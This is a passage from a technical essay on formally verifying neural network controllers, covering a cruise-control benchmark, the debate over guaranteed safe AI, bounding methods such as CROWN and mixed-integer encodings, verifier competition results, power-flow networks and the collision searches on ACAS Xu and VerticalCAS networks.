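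The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. The follower starts between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. Both accelerations are zero at first, and then the lead car brakes with c = −2. For the next five seconds the specification requires

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × follower's speed.

The starting gap is at least 90 − 11 = 79, and the distance required at the start is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2, or about 52. The tool CORA computed an over-approximation of the reachable set and proved the property in 3.2 seconds.

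Now replace the network with a follower that just holds its speed. The worst case combines the smallest gap with the slowest lead car and the fastest follower. Without drag, the lead car's acceleration is −2(1 − e^(−2t)). Integrating twice and subtracting the follower's motion gives

gap = 79 + 2.8t − t² − ½(1 − e^(−2t)).

After five seconds the distance between the cars is 67.5, or about 67 with drag on the lead car. The required distance is still 52, so a follower that never brakes satisfies the rule by a wide margin. It first breaks the rule after about 6.6 seconds and hits the lead car after about 10.3.

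The proof is correct, but it shows little about braking. It does rule out a network that speeds up steadily by 0.8 or more throughout the five seconds. Small changes would make the property more demanding. A follower that holds a constant speed would fail if the property covered seven seconds, if the starting gap could be less than about 64, or if the lead car braked twice as hard. The five-second proof does not show whether the network would pass these versions.

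A US rule for new cars, which applies to most manufacturers from September 2029, sets a much harsher test than the benchmark. In eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, both cars are travelling at 50 or 80 kilometres per hour when the lead car, 12 to 40 metres ahead, brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g. The benchmark's lead car brakes at about 0.2 g, if its distances are in metres. A car that held its speed would crash within about five seconds in the gentlest version of the US test and in just over two in the harshest, so no car can pass without braking. However, the test covers a limited number of runs on a dry track.

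### Can real hazards be specified?

Everything in the benchmark can be measured. Critics of formal verification as a route to AI safety object that the worst hazards can't be. A proof covers only what is in the mathematical model. For a system that talks to people or designs molecules, the model would have to include human minds or bodies, and nobody has the equations or data to do this. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what some proposals demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

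*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defends the criticized approach, in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One of its replies is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 95% over the 50 control steps of the cruise control benchmark, but almost zero over an hour of driving, which has 36,000 such steps. Keeping it at 99% for the hour would require an ε below about 3 in 10 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify such a figure in an open world.

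Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs only one course of events to succeed and can correct mistakes on the way, while a safety proof has to cover every course of events.

The best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Ivanov and colleagues could test their assumption about laser beams because it was in the equations. For human behaviour, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying a set of possible actions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, much as the safe-distance formula does with braking. This works as long as the set is small enough for the system to remain useful.

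Control engineers have long dealt with inaccurate models by proving robustness, meaning that a property holds for a whole range of plants. In the running example from the first section, the plant multiplies a deviation by 1.2 at each step and the network subtracts 0.7 times the deviation. If the true factor is a different constant p, the deviation still shrinks towards zero as long as p − 0.7 lies between −1 and 1, which means p must lie between −0.3 and 1.7. Ullrich and colleagues want to extend such ideas to AI in general by defining stability and robustness broadly and then adapting the definitions to each type of system. They acknowledge that this is difficult, partly because control systems can influence their surroundings, while most AI systems are only exposed to theirs.

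The engineers' case is strong for cruise control, cooling towers and docking spacecraft, where harm depends on a few measurable quantities and feedback corrects moderate errors in the model. The critics are right about general-purpose chatbots, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* largely concedes the difficulty. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, people disagree about borderline cases, and a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. Driverless cars fall in between, because a collision is easy to define but a proof has to assume something about other drivers.

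The wording of the property can matter as much as the type of system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early projects. If the property forbids a fixed list of sequences, the machine only has to compare strings of letters, and the proof needs no biology. But a new pathogen would not be on the list, and proving that the machine never makes anything harmful would require the biology that Hatfield-Dodds considers out of reach.

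## Bounding the outputs of one network, with power grids as the case

Most proofs about a controlled system require finding limits that a fixed network's outputs cannot exceed when each input stays within a given range. In a closed loop, a verifier has to solve this problem again at every time step. A network that plans how much power each generator on a grid should produce completes its task in one pass, so limits on its outputs are useful on their own.

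The methods differ in precision and computing time. The running example shows how, with x anywhere between −1 and 1:

u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x).

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. A positive weight multiplies both limits, and a negative weight also swaps them. ReLU never decreases, so one can apply it to each limit separately. In the example, both hidden neurons output a value between 0 and 1. The first contributes between −0.7 and 0 to u and the second between 0 and 0.7, so u lies between −0.7 and 0.7.

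The interval from −0.7 to 0.7 happens to be the exact range of u, but it does not record which u goes with which x. This matters when the output acts on the plant, whose next state is 1.2x + u. Since 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, adding the intervals gives a next state between −1.9 and 1.9, while the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because it allows x = 1 and u = 0.7 to occur together, although the network returns −0.7 when x is 1.

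Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It is sound but not complete. In deep networks the bounds it gives are often too wide to be useful, because the calculation treats the inputs to each layer as independent of one another.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, the method at the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN, keeps the link to x by enclosing the output between two straight-line functions of the input. If a neuron's input z can be anything from l to h, with l negative and h positive, Li and colleagues use

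αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where α is any number between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is itself a straight line and needs no approximation.

In the example l is −1 and h is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Take α = ½. For an upper limit on u, use the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative:

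u ≤ −0.7(½x) + 0.7 × ½(1 − x) = −0.7x + 0.35.

The lower limit is −0.7x − 0.35 by the same argument, so u is within 0.35 of −0.7x. The next state is then within 0.35 of 0.5x, so it lies between −0.85 and 0.85. This proves that a deviation of 1 shrinks, which interval bounds could not prove.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its linear bounds until only the inputs remain. It first needs limits on every hidden neuron, which it can find by treating each one as an output in turn. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The method is sound but not complete, which means its bounds always hold but may be too loose to prove a property that is true.

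The best α depends on which quantity is being bounded. With the same slope α for both neurons, the limits on the next state are ±(1.2 − 0.7α), so α = 1 gives the exact range of ±0.5. The limits on u alone are ±(0.7 + 0.7α), so α = 0 is best, and α = ½ gives looser limits than plain intervals. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps for each property. This takes longer, but every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any time.

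### Exact encodings

A mixed-integer program describes the network exactly, using linear inequalities and variables that can only be 0 or 1. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, give the usual form for a neuron with input z, output y and on/off variable b:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hb, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

If b = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. If b = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so a solver can maximise any linear combination of inputs and outputs. In the running example, the maximum next state is 0.5, at x = 1.

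If b could take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities would only confine y to the triangle between the ReLU and the upper line that CROWN uses. Requiring b to be a whole number makes the bounds more precise but also harder to compute.

The other exact approach is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which each neuron becomes the statement "either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0". To prove that the next state never exceeds 0.5, one adds the statement that it does and looks for a contradiction. If the first neuron is on, x is at least 0 and the second neuron outputs 0, so the next state is 0.5x, which cannot exceed 0.5. If the first neuron is off, there is also a contradiction, so the property holds. Good solvers record which choices caused a contradiction and avoid repeating them.

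Both encodings are sound and complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, but solving time can double with each neuron that could be either on or off. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* that networks with smooth activations have no general encoding of this kind.

### Why the exact problem is hard

The exact problem is to decide whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) states as a theorem that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, by running the network on it and looking at the output, but finding one is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

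The second half uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether some variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three parts, such as "a or b or not d". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that turns such lists into networks with one hidden layer. One way to do this is as follows.

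Each variable has an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The clause above has the neuron ReLU(d − a − b), which outputs 1 if a and b are false and d is true, the only setting that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other true/false setting. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of all clause neurons. With true/false inputs, it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

Inputs such as 0.5 could cheat, so the second output adds up

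ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all inputs x. This expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem. With v variables and c clauses, the network needs only c + 2v hidden neurons. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT fast, and no known method does that.

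*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs the step that forces inputs to be 0 or 1 in the original hardness proof by Katz and colleagues. The problem remains hard even when the shape of the network is restricted. Sälzer and Lange (2021) prove this for networks with a single layer in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks with only four neurons per layer.

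All these results concern the worst case, but four tools solved all 100 random formulas in the competition's benchmark within the time limit. The formulas have up to 100 variables each, and trying every setting of 100 variables would take longer than the age of the universe.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with linear bounds for the whole problem. If these do not show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem in two, bounds each part, and continues until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample.

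In the running example, one split at zero removes the error of 0.35. Neither neuron can change state within either half, so the linear bounds give u = −0.7x exactly.

Splitting the input range works well when there are few inputs. Li and colleagues recommend multiplying the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, and splitting the input with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once. With 100 inputs, however, halving each range once would create 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. For such networks, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, with a neuron on in one branch and off in the other.

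The β in α,β-CROWN lets the verifier use that assumption without redoing every bound. Suppose the verifier assumes that the first neuron is on, so that x ≥ 0, but still computes over the full range from −1 to 1. The second neuron cannot lower the next state, which is therefore at least 0.5x. Over the full range, this gives a lower limit of −0.5. When x ≥ 0, subtracting βx with a positive β cannot make the expression larger. The minimum of 0.5x − βx over the full range is therefore also a valid lower limit for this branch. With β = 0.5, this limit is 0, which is exact.

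Once a branch fixes every neuron as active or inactive, a ReLU network is linear within that branch, so branch and bound is complete if it has enough time. In the worst case it is as slow as the exact encodings, so engineers set a time limit, and the verifier returns "unknown" if it reaches that limit without an answer.

Smooth networks never become exactly linear, so the approximation has to improve as the pieces shrink. Entesari and Fazlyab compare three kinds of bound. The simplest uses the output at the centre of a piece and the Lipschitz constant, and its error is proportional to the width of the piece. The second also uses the slope at the centre and how fast the slope can change, which makes the error proportional to the square of the width. The third adds information about curvature, which makes it proportional to the cube. Halving the width therefore divides the error by two, four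 or eight, depending on the bound. The more detailed bounds are not always better on large pieces, so Entesari and Fazlyab compute all three and keep the tightest.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, containing 3,373 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

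| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters in each network | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sentences for chatbots | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes on average | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
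| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Checking small networks has become much faster. When researchers first checked the collision avoidance networks, a single property could take days, and some checks never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems in under two minutes each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, which depends mainly on how many neurons could be either on or off. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel of a photograph, which leaves most neurons fixed in one state. One benchmark demonstrates the effect of undecided neurons by rewriting networks to compute the same function with more of them, which makes the same property harder to prove.

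Success rates also depend on the choice of problems. The vision transformer benchmark excludes problems that simple linear bounds could prove and problems for which a search found a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the benchmark. This result needs confirmation, because the benchmark contains few if any false properties, and a faulty tool that declared every property proved could score just as well.

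Results on six image classifiers, which their developers trained to be easy to verify, give a better idea of the success rate on ordinary problems. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark based on these networks, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each one, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It failed to finish on 5% of the 60,000 problems, and on 14% of those for the worst network.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gives an idea of how much splitting helps. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because it returned results on fewer benchmarks and several of its benchmarks exclude easy proofs.

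Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers by NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one by α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. An engineer who depends on a proof would benefit from repeating it with a second, independently written tool.

### Networks that plan generator output

Grid operators decide how much power each generator should produce by looking for the cheapest plan that meets demand and keeps every generator, voltage and power line within its limits. This calculation is called alternating current (AC) optimal power flow. It is difficult because power is the product of voltage and current, so the equations are not linear. A neural network can learn from thousands of solved cases and then produce a plan for new demand almost at once, but the plan may break a limit.

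The 68 power-flow problems that α,β-CROWN solved in the competition cover small changes around a known pattern of demand. The people who proposed the problems also set the permitted violations so that a simple search would find no counterexample. The score therefore reflects the verifier's speed more than the networks' safety. Giraud and colleagues take on the harder task of bounding violations over the whole range of demand.

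The four benchmark grids had 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Each consumer's demand could range from 60% to 100% of its nominal value. The networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons and came in two designs. A "power network" outputs generator settings, and a conventional solver then computes the grid's remaining values. A "voltage network" outputs the voltage at every bus, and formulas then use these voltages to calculate all currents, line flows and generator outputs.

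The voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the conventional calculation, and the power networks were 40 to 140 times faster. The voltage networks are also easier to verify in full. The power networks rely on a solver that repeats a calculation until it converges. Linear bounds cannot pass through this solver because it is not a fixed formula, so Giraud and colleagues could certify only the generator settings for these networks.

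### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training penalises violations on the training examples. Giraud and colleagues added a penalty on the upper bounds that CROWN computes for violations over the whole range of demand. Gradient descent can reduce these bounds because they vary smoothly enough with the network's weights.

The products of voltage and current need linear bounds too. If a voltage v is at least v₀ and a current i is at least i₀, then (v − v₀)(i − i₀) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

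vi ≥ v₀i + i₀v − v₀i₀.

Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure. The error in each is at most the width of the voltage range times the width of the current range, and a quarter of that at the midpoint of both ranges. Narrower ranges for voltage and current therefore give much tighter bounds on power. For this reason, training began with the ordinary penalties, added worst-case penalties on voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data, and added worst-case penalties on generators after 300 passes.

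After training, Giraud and colleagues used the full α,β-CROWN to certify an upper bound on the largest possible violation. The verifier can only check whether violations stay below a given threshold, so they searched for the bound by repeated halving. If the verifier proves that violations stay below 4, the next test is 2. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the next test is higher. Each search was limited to 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the others. The certified bound may be far above the true maximum.

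The table gives results for the voltage networks, first with ordinary training and then with the worst-case penalty. The values are per unit, which for voltage means multiples of the nominal voltage.

| Buses | Generator power: worst in 5,000 tests | Generator power: certified ceiling | Voltage: certified ceiling | Line flow: certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
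| 118 | 1.21 → 1.48 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300 | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

For the power networks, the upper bounds on generator power fell by 45% to 89%. (The paper's text gives 55% as the smallest reduction, but its table implies about 45% for two of the grids.) The upper bound on generator voltage fell to 0.10 or less on every grid.

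### What the reductions mean

The certified upper bounds fell sharply, but the worst violations found in tests hardly changed, except on the 57-bus grid, where the worst violation for generator power tripled. For the 793-bus grid, the figures establish only that the true worst case was between 0.75 and 3,820 before and is between 0.76 and 4.66 now. If one unit is 100 megawatts, as is usual for such grids, 3,820 units is about 29 times the grid's total nominal demand. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values largely to loose bounds.

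Some of the excess could be real. When a line with very little impedance joins two buses, a small voltage error implies a huge current. Giraud and colleagues give an example in which a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50. So it is unclear how much the new training improved the networks' behaviour and how much it only made them easier to verify. Easier verification would still be valuable to an operator, because a network that behaves well but has a ceiling of 3,820 offers no assurance.

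An average error over all generators and thousands of cases can be tiny even if one generator is badly wrong in one case. For the 793-bus voltage network with the new training, the average violation of generator power limits was about 0.001. The worst violation found in tests was about 760 times as large, and the certified upper bound was about 4,660 times as large. The training penalty has the same weakness in a milder form because it averages the worst cases of all generators. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the certified generator violations were below 0.5% of capacity, but one generator's was nearly 11%.

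An exact encoding could in principle replace the upper bounds with true maxima. But the largest voltage network has 750 ReLUs, each of which may need a binary variable, and the products of voltage and current also make the optimisation problem quadratic. Giraud and colleagues say that such problems often become intractable, but they do not test an exact encoding against CROWN. Earlier attempts to use exact encodings during training needed several networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at each step. Using CROWN increased the training time for the largest voltage network from 20 hours to 28.

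Generator violations are the easiest to fix because software can cut any setting back to its limit, but another generator must then supply the missing power, which changes the flows elsewhere. Voltages and line flows cannot be corrected so directly. An upper bound of 0.35 on voltage violations is far too high for a grid that has to stay within several percent of nominal voltage, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the bound may need to be lowered before widespread use.

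The best result is the zero for line flows on the 57-bus grid, which means that the network's predicted voltages overload no line for any pattern of demand in the range. But these voltages do not match the requested demand exactly. On average, they supply each consumer with about 98% of the requested active power (the part that does useful work) on the 57-bus grid and about 85% on the 793-bus grid. The proof covers only the predicted grid state, and the real flows will differ once consumers draw the power they need. A power network avoids this mismatch because its solver balances the grid, but nobody can yet certify the resulting line flows.

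All four grids are models used for research. Giraud and colleagues do not name any grid operator that uses such a network to set its generators, and they treat safe deployment as a goal for future work. They also leave out limits on how quickly generators can change their output, which would make each plan depend on the previous one.

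## Following network and vehicle over time, with aircraft collision avoidance as the case

Forward reachability analysis follows a controlled system through time by calculating with sets of states. It starts with the set of possible initial states, finds a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, and repeats from there. Each step requires bounding the network's output and then the physical system's response to it. Li and colleagues call the resulting sequence of sets a forward reachable tube. If no set in the tube contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps the tube covers.

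### Why the bounds swell

In the running example, the plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) and the network returns u = −0.7x, so x halves at every step. Initially, x can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The table compares the true range of x with two over-approximations.

| Step | True range | Linear bounds (α = ½) | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.85 | ±1.9 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.72 | ±3.61 |
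| 5 | ±0.03 | ±0.44 | ±24.8 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±0.20 | ±613 |

Intervals don't capture the link between x and u, so each step multiplies the width by 1.9, compared with 0.85 for the linear bounds. The intervals make a stable loop look unstable because each step starts from the inflated result of the last one.

Cutting the starting range into slices reduces the error. With twenty slices of width 0.1, plain intervals give ±0.57 after one step instead of ±1.9. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Twenty slices per variable make 160,000 pieces for four variables and about four quadrillion for twelve.

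Exact calculation avoids the error, but the reachable set can become complex. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) relates that complexity to the number of neurons that could be either on or off, which depends on the number of time steps as well as on the network. If a network with 100 neurons acts 50 times, the number can reach 5,000, because each neuron is counted once per time step.

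With two or more state variables, the shape of the set causes a further error. For example, a plant might only rotate its state by 45 degrees at each step, with an upright square as the starting set. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. At the next step, the analysis rotates that box and encloses it in a larger one. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) names this wrapping effect as the reason methods that analysed the network and the plant separately, passing sets between them, often lost precision quickly.

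One remedy is to replace the box with a zonotope, a box that may be skewed and may have extra pairs of parallel sides, because it can be rotated without losing precision. Another is symbolic reachability, which expresses the current state in terms of the starting state across several steps at once, whereas concrete reachability stores only a box after each step. For the rotating square, the eight-step formula reduces to "each coordinate equals its starting value", so the box does not grow.

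### Backward from the danger

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that lead to them. If none of these earlier states is a permitted starting state, the system is safe.

If the running example includes a disturbance d of up to 0.1 in either direction, the next state is 0.5x + d. With x ≥ 2 counted as unsafe, a state of 3.8 may become unsafe in one step, and any state from 4.2 upwards will be unsafe at the next step whatever the disturbance. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a target from states that must reach it. A safety proof has to rule out every state that may reach danger, and it remains valid if its estimate of that set includes too many states. A proof that the system reaches a goal needs states that must reach it, so the estimate can leave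 some out but cannot include extra ones. In the example, the lowest state that may be unsafe after two steps is 7.4, and this limit moves further from the starting range of −1 to 1 with each additional step.

Backward analysis is difficult because many inputs can give the same output, so one cannot simply run a network in reverse. It is still attractive when there are far fewer dangerous states than starting states. For example, two aircraft can begin an encounter in many ways, but they have to be very close to collide.

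### Networks in place of a table

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems, and its variant ACAS Xu tells uncrewed aircraft when to turn. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the decision logic as a large numeric table. Researchers proposed replacing the table in an early prototype of ACAS Xu with neural networks, which need about a thousandth of the storage.

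The proposed system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

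Most work on these networks has examined one of them at a time. A typical property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. This is worth proving, but a network that satisfies the property could still command the turn and cancel it a second later.

A violation of such a property is equally hard to interpret. Another property covers an intruder that is distant and much slower, and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate it, and that for one of them the violations make up at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers. But only the action with the lowest score affects the flight. A violation means that the network ranks "clear of conflict", or doing nothing, as the worst choice when the intruder poses little threat. This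 may cause a needless turn, but does not necessarily cause a collision.

Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed smaller networks inspired by ACAS X together with the motion of the aircraft. They divided the input space into small cells, bounded the advisories the networks could give in each, and followed every way an encounter could unfold. They proved safety for systems that give horizontal advisories and for systems that give vertical ones, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened the limits on how the aircraft could move. The horizontal analysis took 227 processor hours for 74 million cells, even though it used a single fixed speed for each aircraft.

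### The search that started from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed all 45 networks over the full range of speeds. They made assumptions that favour the system, namely that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory instantly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. It counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally while at the same altitude, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision.

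The search works backwards from the collisions. Bak and Tran first cut all the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces by position, speeds, heading, last advisory and whether the altitude difference was changing. For each piece they undo one second of flight. A turn at a constant rate c looks nonlinear when one writes it with a heading angle, but the two components of velocity obey

dv_x/dt = −c v_y and dv_y/dt = c v_x,

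which is linear. The set of states one second earlier therefore has an exact formula, with no wrapping error.

This step assumed a particular advisory, so Bak and Tran next find where in the earlier set the network issues it. They round the position, speeds and heading before these enter the network, at first to cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This leaves finitely many inputs, so they can run the network on each one. They discard the cells where it issues a different advisory and go back another second from the rest. A branch ends when it has no predecessors left, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

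Such a path belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappears, they halve the cell sizes and search again. They prove that this procedure ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original system. Because the procedure only runs the networks, it would work equally well for networks of any size or type, as long as they have few inputs.

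The first attempt usually took less than a minute to find a collision in the original system.

### What went wrong in the encounters

In one of these encounters, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system commands a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and 56 seconds later the two are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help by allowing an earlier turn. The published figures suggest that the choice of turn also mattered. A strong left turn for 30 seconds from the same moment, followed by straight flight, would have kept the aircraft about 5,500 feet apart.

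In the most troubling case, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second and has already cleared the intruder's path. If it had continued straight, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away. The system instead orders a right turn and keeps the aircraft turning right, which brings it within 254 feet of the intruder. Bak and Tran observe that engineers would not see this problem from the usual measure of such systems. They compare the number of collisions in simulation with and without the system, and the total can fall even if the system causes some new collisions.

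In a slower encounter, the likely cause is the way the input encodes an angle. The intruder's bearing runs from −π to π, and the two ends meet directly behind the aircraft. When the intruder drifts across this point, its position hardly changes, but the network's input jumps by a full circle. In a trace lasting 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right at the moment of this jump, shortly before the collision.

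Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause, and the evidence supports little more than that. In the chase from behind, the bearing makes the same jump but the advisory does not change, so a discontinuity in the input allows an abrupt reversal but does not always produce one. One could test the explanation by training the networks on the sine and cosine of the bearing, which do not jump, and checking whether the collision disappears.

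### The proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and with a finer search they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

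The proof does not cover the original networks, because they may give a different advisory for a state that lies between the rounded values. Engineers could make the proof apply by building the rounding into the aircraft's system. Bak and Tran recommend this for certification and expect it to reduce performance slightly. The system would then behave like a large lookup table whose entries the networks compute when needed.

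The proof is also limited to speeds above 1,090 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, so it would help few uncrewed aircraft. And the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close by 2,400 feet in a second, so they could fly through the forbidden circle, which is 1,000 feet across, between two checks. Bak and Tran mention that standard methods can extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

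### What random simulation finds

An earlier evaluation of the compressed system used 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres. Bak and Tran simulated the same number under their own ideal assumptions, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole operating range, and repeated this 100 times. In level flight, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so if collisions occur independently, about 93% of such batches would contain none.

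Simulation also missed the more surprising collisions. In 150 million simulated encounters in level flight, every intruder that collided was flying at 928 feet per second or more, although the backward search had found a collision with an intruder at 390. In the simulations with changing altitude, the fastest aircraft to collide flew at 343 feet per second, compared with 964 in the search. From the simulations alone, an engineer might have concluded that the danger was limited to very fast intruders and very slow aircraft.

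The search shows that the networks can cause collisions under ideal conditions, which is a reason to reject or change them. The counts are not accident rates, because the even sampling gives every pair of speeds the same weight, while real traffic rarely pairs an aircraft at 130 feet per second with an intruder at 1,000.

The findings also do not apply to ACAS Xu as it has developed since. The networks were proposed as a way to compress an early prototype, and researchers use them as a stand-in for the system. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. I* now sets minimum performance standards for ACAS Xu equipment. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes tests that the company flew around airports for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tested system is based on ACAS X and is intended for uncrewed aircraft.

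### Climbing and descending

VerticalCAS, a second stand-in, advises pilots to climb or descend. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes it as open-source logic "loosely modeled" on the vertical part of ACAS X. VerticalCAS is one of the 12 problems in the 2026 competition for closed-loop verification tools reported by Sasaki and colleagues.

The competition version has nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each, one for each previous advisory. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending at one of four rates. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, but the tools simplified this by always using either the middle or the worst one.

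| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted |

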